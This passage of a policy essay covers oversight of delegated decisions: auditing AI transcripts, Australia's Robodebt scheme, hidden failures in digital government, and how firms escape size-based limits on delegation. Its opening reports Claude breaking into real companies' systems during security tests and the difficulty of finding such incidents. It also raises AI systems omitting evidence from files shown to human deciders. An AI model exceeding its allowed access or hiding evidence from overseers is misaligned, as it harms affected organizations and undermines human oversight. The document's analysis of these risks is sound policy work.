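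Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a better idea of how hard such records are to search. Claude had broken into real companies' systems during security tests, after a configuration error connected it to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, staff collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came across relevant transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automatic filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review.

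At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the 9.2 million, and 4,000 years to read the full set. So an organization that delegates a lot to AI will probably have to delegate much of the checking too. A model that reviews work like its own may miss the same things that led to the mistake, although Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents again. The fourth incident also somewhat supports the hopeful view, because Anthropic found it while preparing to show its records to an outsider.

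### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government program that demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, many of whom didn't owe it. It ran for more than four years even though Australia had an ombudsman, tribunals and independent courts. The program used simple arithmetic instead of AI, but the government had delegated to it a decision that required judgment.

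The Department of Human Services wanted to find people who had hidden earnings while receiving benefits. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by the number of fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and received benefits in the second half. The system would count A$1,000 of income in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she had truthfully reported earning nothing. She would then have to prove that she hadn't hidden any income. If she couldn't, the department would demand some of her benefits back.

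The program raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 of them. The current government uses a wider count of more than 500,000 victims.

Officials had reason to doubt the program from the beginning, because legal advice from 2014 warned that averaging income in this way might not be consistent with the law. The Robodebt Royal Commission later found that the proposal put to cabinet ministers in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled another department while preparing that proposal.

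| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The program starts as a pilot |
| End of 2016 | Critics attack its accuracy and question whether it is legal |
| January 2017 | The department pauses it to make improvements |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman finds that it follows the law, and it resumes |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that parts of the averaging process are unlawful |
| November 2019 | The Federal Court rules against it, and the government stops relying on averaging alone |
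| 2020 | The government agrees to a A$1.2 billion settlement |

The Ombudsman's investigation should have had a competent outsider read the records. But a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The Royal Commission had found that the Ombudsman received the 2014 legal advice, but with a false explanation that officials had since changed the proposal to address it. The investigation helped the program continue for another two and a half years instead of stopping it.

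Tribunals did better in individual cases. Numerous first-level rulings rejected income averaging while Robodebt was running, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the department could keep sending the same letter to everyone else. The program ended only after the government's top legal adviser and a court with the power to make binding orders rejected the method.

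### Who audits the state

Government bodies do most of the auditing of government. In Australia, an Ombudsman and an Auditor-General examine departments, tribunals review individual decisions, and courts can declare a program unlawful. In the United States, GAO audits agencies for Congress, and many agencies have their own inspectors general. Apart from the courts and tribunals, most of these bodies can publish findings and recommend changes but can't order an agency to stop.

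The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined why government lawyers, the main administrative tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner hadn't stopped the program. One of its 57 recommendations was that the government consider setting up a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also wanted departments to release the rules and algorithms they use, so that independent experts could examine them. Other recommendations would require officials to help the Ombudsman and publish tribunal rulings that raise important legal points. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on agencies' responses to the Ombudsman.

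A government department has less to lose from an audit than a bank does, because it has no license and taxpayers pay any compensation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but it referred neither to prosecutors because it didn't have enough admissible evidence.

A new government set up the Royal Commission into Robodebt after winning the May 2022 election against the government that ran the scheme. Kulveit and colleagues fear that states will listen less to citizens as they delegate more to AI. If that happens, the kind of political pressure that led to the commission, the fullest audit of Robodebt, would weaken.

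### Whether capable states hide their failures

Robodebt attracted public criticism within about 18 months, but the public may never hear about some failures. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that efficient administrations can absorb their errors before anyone outside notices. The title refers to imperial China, where officials who drafted documents and chose which reports reached the emperor could gain much of his power while he kept the right to decide.

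Niu looked for signs of this in ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. For each country and year, Niu checked whether the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported AI failures, had at least one recorded incident. Niu compared this with the country's score the year before on a 0-to-1 United Nations index of how well governments provide services online. The analysis compared each country with itself over time and allowed for a steady trend across all ten.

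A 0.1 rise in a country's score was associated with a drop of about 10 percentage points in the chance that the database recorded any incident there the next year. The score was not clearly related to the number of incidents per person. Niu concludes that digital government may keep failures from becoming public without making them less common.

This is weak evidence. The main result uses only 80 observations and misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. A second version meets that standard but includes only six countries, because it has to leave out countries that had incidents every year or in no year. The United Nations publishes its index every two years, so many yearly observations can't contain a new score. Recorded incidents probably jumped after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which a steady trend can't account for.

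The measures don't fit the argument very closely either. The database includes failures by private companies, which a government's online services would do little to hide. Niu acknowledges that the results can't show whether a government hides its failures or prevents them.

Robodebt, Niu's example of a digital system that kept bad news from ministers, only partly fits that description. Officials did hide legal advice, but the program's problems were public for almost three years before it stopped. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the ministers' political opponents, accuses the ministers of repeatedly dismissing or ignoring warnings. If that is right, publicity alone wasn't enough to make them act on the problems.

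### Handing over judgment without breaking a rule

An organization could also pass every audit and still hand over most of its judgment to AI. Suppose a bank lists all its AI systems, validates them thoroughly and answers every question from its supervisor. Over five years, the share of loan applications it decides without a person rises from 10% to 95%. If no rule limits that share, the auditors have no violation to report.

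Good auditing might even speed up delegation. Validators mainly check whether a model's predictions are accurate. If 2% of the loans the model approves go bad, compared with 3% of those loan officers approve, the validation report gives managers a good reason to stop officers from overruling the model. The bank would make better loans, and its customers might be happier. The loss of human influence would appear only when many organizations had done the same.

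*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) criticizes current AI governance for a similar reason. It describes that governance as too reactive and too concerned with compliance, and argues that rules based on individual rights struggle to address shifts of power across a whole society. Every applicant to the bank could receive a fair decision, a clear explanation and a chance to appeal, even if people no longer had much say in who got credit.

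Defenders of auditing can reply that the problem here is a missing rule, and that audits can change what firms do when the rule is clear. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports them. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to check their pollution against fixed legal limits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that these auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

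For about half of the 473 factories in the experiment, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories they audited also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other factories. That reduction is modest, but the legal limits stayed the same and only the auditing changed. Large companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, as the Gujarat factories did before the experiment.

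Compliance with a limit on delegation would be harder to measure than smoke emissions. A regulator could require a person to spend at least two minutes on each loan refusal, but an officer could leave the file open for two minutes without reading it. Testing whether officers catch mistakes might work better. An auditor could secretly add 100 plainly wrong recommendations to an officer's queue, count how many the officer approved, and have someone correct them before they reached a customer. If the officer approved 95, the bank's human sign-off would be little more than a formality.

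This test would still miss cases where the AI system left important evidence out of the file. Niu suggests that systems should record which documents they found but didn't show to the person deciding, and why. An auditor could then check whether a lending system regularly left out, say, letters from applicants explaining a missed payment. Niu doubts that private companies under competitive pressure will reliably slow their decisions for such checks, and expects the checks to come mainly from regulation and from the conditions governments set when they buy software.

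## Whether limits on large organizations hold if small ones are exempt

Suppose a government required insurers to have a person examine each claim before refusing it, but exempted insurers with fewer than 500 employees to spare them the expense. Some refusals would then probably move to the exempt companies. Economists call this shift leakage.

### Four ways the limit can erode

Customers may switch to exempt rivals. An insurer with 80 employees could let AI refuse claims without human review, save the reviewers' wages and charge lower premiums. Even if every large insurer obeyed the rule, customers who switched to the small one would lose that review.

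A large insurer could also outsource the decisions to a claims company with 40 employees. The insurer can then dismiss its own reviewers, unless the law holds it responsible for decisions that others make on its behalf.

Firms near the threshold can adjust their size to qualify for the exemption. An insurer with 600 employees could split into two companies of 300 each, and a growing one could stop hiring at 499 and let AI handle the extra customers.

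Finally, large firms can lobby to relax the rule. An insurer that is losing customers can truthfully tell legislators that the rule sends business to competitors who review nothing, and this argument gets stronger as more customers leave. Legislators could respond by covering the small firms too, but thousands of them would object, so relaxing the rule may be easier.

### How much business would move

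The damage depends mainly on how much more cheaply the exempt firms can operate. Suppose capped firms sell 70% of an industry's output, and all firms charge the same price before the cap. Economists measure how readily buyers switch by the elasticity of substitution. If it is 4, a 1% rise in capped firms' prices relative to their rivals' reduces their relative quantity by about 4%. When capped firms charge p times as much as exempt ones,

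capped quantity / exempt quantity = (0.7 / 0.3) × p⁻⁴.

If the cap raises capped firms' relative costs by 5% and they pass it all on to customers, p is 1.05 and p⁻⁴ is about 0.82. The ratio falls from 2.33 to 1.92, so capped firms' share falls from 70% to about 66%. If their relative costs rise by 30% instead, the ratio falls to 0.82 and their share to about 45%.

| Rise in capped firms' relative price | Share if elasticity is 2 | Share if elasticity is 4 | Share if elasticity is 8 |
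|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 66% | 61% |
| 10% | 66% | 61% | 52% |
| 30% | 58% | 45% | 22% |

The elasticity is probably high for car insurance, which people can compare online, and low for hospitals, since a patient may have only one nearby. Shopping agents that check every seller could raise the elasticity in many markets.

The price gap depends on how much of a firm's work the cap covers and how much AI would save on that work. Suppose human review makes up 6% of a firm's costs, and AI can do it for a fifth of the price. A firm that replaces its reviewers with AI cuts its costs by 4.8%, so a firm that keeps them has costs about 5% higher. For a 30% gap, the cap would have to cover work that makes up about 29% of costs.

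Many important reviews cost far less than that. If doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 denials they signed in two months, at $200 an hour, the reviews would have cost $5 million, or $30 million a year. That is less than 0.02% of Cigna's 2022 revenue of about $180 billion. Paying the claims that a careful doctor would have approved might have cost more.

A rule that protects a few important decisions might therefore cause little leakage, while a cap on AI's share of all of a firm's work could cause a lot. The gap could also widen over time. A cap that costs firms 5% today could, without any change to the rule, cost them 30% once AI can do more of the work it covers.

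A limit can still be useful even if some output shifts to exempt firms. If every firm would otherwise have dropped human review, a cap that keeps it for 45% of output protects much more than no cap. Exempt firms also have to grow to take on that output. In the 30% case, their sales volume rises by more than four fifths if the market stays the same size, and some of them may cross the threshold as they grow.

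### Mortgages after the financial crisis

American mortgage lending shows how customers can move to less regulated firms. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tightened the rules for banks. Shadow banks also make home loans, but they escape most bank regulation because they don't take deposits. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru, 2018) found that shadow banks' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015.

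Shadow banks might have grown anyway because they had better technology, so the economists compared places where the regulatory burden on local banks had risen by different amounts. For each of four sources of burden, including capital requirements and lawsuits over mortgages, banks retreated more where the burden had grown more, and shadow banks partly filled the gap. In a model of the market, regulation accounted for about 60% of shadow banks' growth and technology for about 30%.

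Convenience also seems to have drawn borrowers to online shadow banks, which charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more interest than other lenders, or about $450 a year on a $300,000 loan. An insurer that used AI to settle claims in two minutes might attract customers in the same way, even if it charged slightly more.

The precedent differs from a small-firm exemption because shadow banks escaped the rules through their type of business, not their size. Some, such as Quicken Loans, became very large, so a size threshold would eventually have covered them. Seru (2019) later argued that anyone analyzing a policy for banks should examine its effects on shadow banks too. The same reasoning applies to a cap on delegation, because a regulator who measured only large insurers' compliance could report complete success while their customers were leaving for exempt firms.

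### French firms with 49 employees

The best-known evidence on firms that stay just below a threshold comes from France, where a firm with 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012) used tax data from 1995 to 2007 and found a cluster of firms with 49 employees and a sharp drop at 50. About 12% of firms with 49 employees were exactly the same size the following year, compared with 4% of those with 47.

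The economists estimated the cost of the rules from the excess of firms just below 50 employees and the shortage of firms above that size. In their model, which builds on Lucas's model of managerial talent, a firm that would otherwise have between 50 and 58 employees earns more by stopping at 49. In a 2016 revision, they estimated that the rules raised the labor cost of each worker by 2.3%, partly offset by a fixed saving. A firm with 59 employees would bear a cost of about €13,900 a year.

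They also estimated that the rules cost France 3.4% of GDP, largely because wages didn't fall enough to prevent unemployment. The loss would be 1.3% if wages were fully flexible. Workers and large firms lost, while small firms gained because they could hire at lower wages without following the rules. A threshold can therefore create a political dispute between the firms on either side of it.

Firms just below the 50-worker threshold had unusually high investment per worker, and their employees worked about 1,710 hours a year instead of the expected 1,650. These firms seem to have bought equipment and extended hours to avoid hiring a 50th worker. The same response would be a problem for a limit on AI delegation that exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees, because a firm with 49 would have a reason to use AI instead of hiring another person.

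Other economists doubt that many firms really stayed small. The tax data contain the number of employees each firm declared. When Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated the number from payroll records, which are much harder to falsify, the cluster of firms at 49 employees disappeared. About half of firms just below the threshold declared fewer employees than they had, compared with about 70% just above it. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on.

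Some firms may have avoided their duties by misreporting how many employees they had. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared number of employees passed 49, so compliance seems to have followed the declared number. Officials had little reason to check that number because it didn't affect a firm's taxes, and unions often had no other public figure to use. If firms did misreport to avoid the rules, the 3.4% estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that firms above the threshold complied.

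Garicano and colleagues had judged misreporting unlikely to be a major factor, since employers risked fines and prison, and France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with at least ten employees. They also saw a drop at 50 employees in payroll data, though it was less clear, while Askenazy and colleagues found none. The dispute matters more for a threshold's economic cost than for its coverage, because the rule fails to protect workers whether a firm stops hiring or lies about its size.

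Splitting seems to have been less common. A firm could divide into two affiliates with 25 employees each, but it would need separate accounts and would have to show that the affiliates operated independently. Garicano and colleagues found the drop at 50 employees among stand-alone firms as well as affiliates. The drop was smaller when they counted each group's affiliates together, which suggests that some groups had restructured.

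This avoidance involved a fairly small part of the economy. Manufacturers with 49 to 58 employees produced about 3.5% of manufacturing output, while larger ones produced 71.6%. A bank with 50,000 employees can't plausibly claim to have only 49, so bunching is a weak objection to rules for very large organizations. It could matter more if AI lets a firm with 49 employees serve millions of people.

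### Silicon Valley Bank

In 2018, American legislators gave medium-sized banks the kind of relief that capped firms might seek. Since the financial crisis, banks with at least $50 billion in assets had faced stricter standards. A new law applied those standards automatically only to banks with at least $250 billion, and let the Federal Reserve decide which ones to apply to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, had asked a Senate committee in 2015 to raise the $50 billion threshold, which his bank was then approaching.

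Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of March 10, when it had about $212 billion in assets.

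In its own review, published that April, the Federal Reserve identified four causes. SVB's directors and managers had failed to control its risks, supervisors hadn't appreciated how serious the problems were, and they had been too slow to make the bank fix the problems they found. The fourth cause was that the Federal Reserve had relaxed its rules after the 2018 law and its supervision had become less assertive.

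According to the review, in a passage quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though they would probably have made the bank more resilient. The Federal Reserve's inspector general also investigated and, according to the law firm Davis Polk, criticized the supervisors more heavily, blaming the relaxed rules for weaker supervision only for the period when SVB had $50 billion to $100 billion in assets. That range was above the old threshold but below the new one.

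The argument continued in 2026. In September, an independent review commissioned by the Federal Reserve concluded in its initial findings that supervisors knew, or should have known, about Silicon Valley Bank's main weaknesses, according to Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, cited the review in testimony published on November 30. But before the review published anything, Campbell's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* (2026) had reported doubts about its neutrality. Michael Barr, who led the 2023 review, favored stricter rules, and Bowman favors lighter ones, so each had some reason to prefer the explanation they gave.

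SVB is therefore weak evidence that raising a threshold causes disasters, but better evidence that thresholds can take effect too late. While SVB counted as a regional bank, about eight people supervised it. A team of about 20 took over after it moved into the large-bank category in February 2021, but the stricter standards didn't start to apply until July 2022, eight months before the bank failed. The good ratings SVB had received as a smaller bank also made the new supervisors reluctant to downgrade it.

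A firm that relies on AI agents could grow even faster than SVB. By the time it was large enough for a limit on delegation to apply, regulators might have to choose between disrupting service to millions of customers and giving the firm more time to comply.

### Small-firm relief in AI laws

Few AI laws cap delegation, but several are already more lenient toward small firms. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024 with duties that start in stages, covers uses such as screening job applicants and scoring borrowers at firms of any size. Its relief for smaller firms mostly concerns paperwork and penalties. Small and medium-sized firms, which generally have fewer than 250 employees, can provide simpler technical documentation. The maximum fine for many violations is €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher for large firms and whichever is lower for small ones,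 so a company with €2 million in revenue could pay at most €60,000. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending some of this relief to firms with fewer than 750 employees.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. Both laws regulate companies that build powerful models, so they wouldn't stop a bank, large or small, from letting one decide who gets a loan.

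Colorado's 2024 AI law came closer to the exemption that the hopeful view would require. As passed, it required organizations that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to manage its risks and assess its effects. It exempted those with fewer than 50 full-time employees from many of these duties if they met certain conditions, including not training the system on their own data. Businesses objected, and legislators postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect, so little is known about how the exemption would work in practice.

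A rule can also cover everyone while inspectors concentrate on large firms. Since 2018, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has given people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. This right applies to a café as well as a bank. But the GDPR as adopted also excuses many organizations with fewer than 250 employees from some record-keeping, and a regulator is unlikely to visit the café. The café's customers and job applicants have legal protection, but the rule only covers them in practice if somebody can check whether the café complies.

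### Other thresholds and contracts with suppliers

Defenders of limits on large organizations can reply that the threshold doesn't have to be based on the number of employees. A revenue threshold would cover an 80-person insurer that collected $2 billion in premiums, and an asset threshold would cover a hedge fund like LTCM. Both might miss a ten-person company that decided loan applications for 50 banks, because it might have little revenue and almost no assets. A threshold based on how many decisions an organization makes about other people would cover that company.

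Counting decisions is also difficult, because the company might report a million refusals as a single decision to adopt a scoring model. The French experience suggests that regulators shouldn't rely on firms' unchecked numbers. Banks' records of applications could help verify the count, much as payroll records showed how many people French firms actually employed.

Legislators can discourage companies from splitting up to qualify for an exemption by treating companies under common ownership as one, as California does when it counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. They can also avoid a sudden jump in duties at the threshold. If a firm had to provide human review only for refusals beyond its first 10,000 each year, its 10,001st refusal would require one review instead of 10,001, so it would have little reason to stay just below the threshold.

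Contracts offer a way to deal with outsourcing. A large insurer could require its claims company to keep records, let auditors in and have a person review each refusal, and the law could hold the insurer responsible if it didn't. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already requires something similar in finance. Contracts for technology that supports a bank's critical functions must give the bank and its regulators rights to inspect and audit the supplier. Under such contracts, a small supplier would have to meet its large customers' standards.

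Contracts can't stop customers from switching to an exempt rival, because the rival isn't a supplier of the firm they leave. Legislators could prevent this in insurance and banking by applying the rule to every licensed firm, since even a ten-person insurer needs a license. Shops and employers in most industries don't need a license to set prices or choose whom to hire, so for those decisions regulators would have to find the small firms or work through the banks and model providers those firms use.
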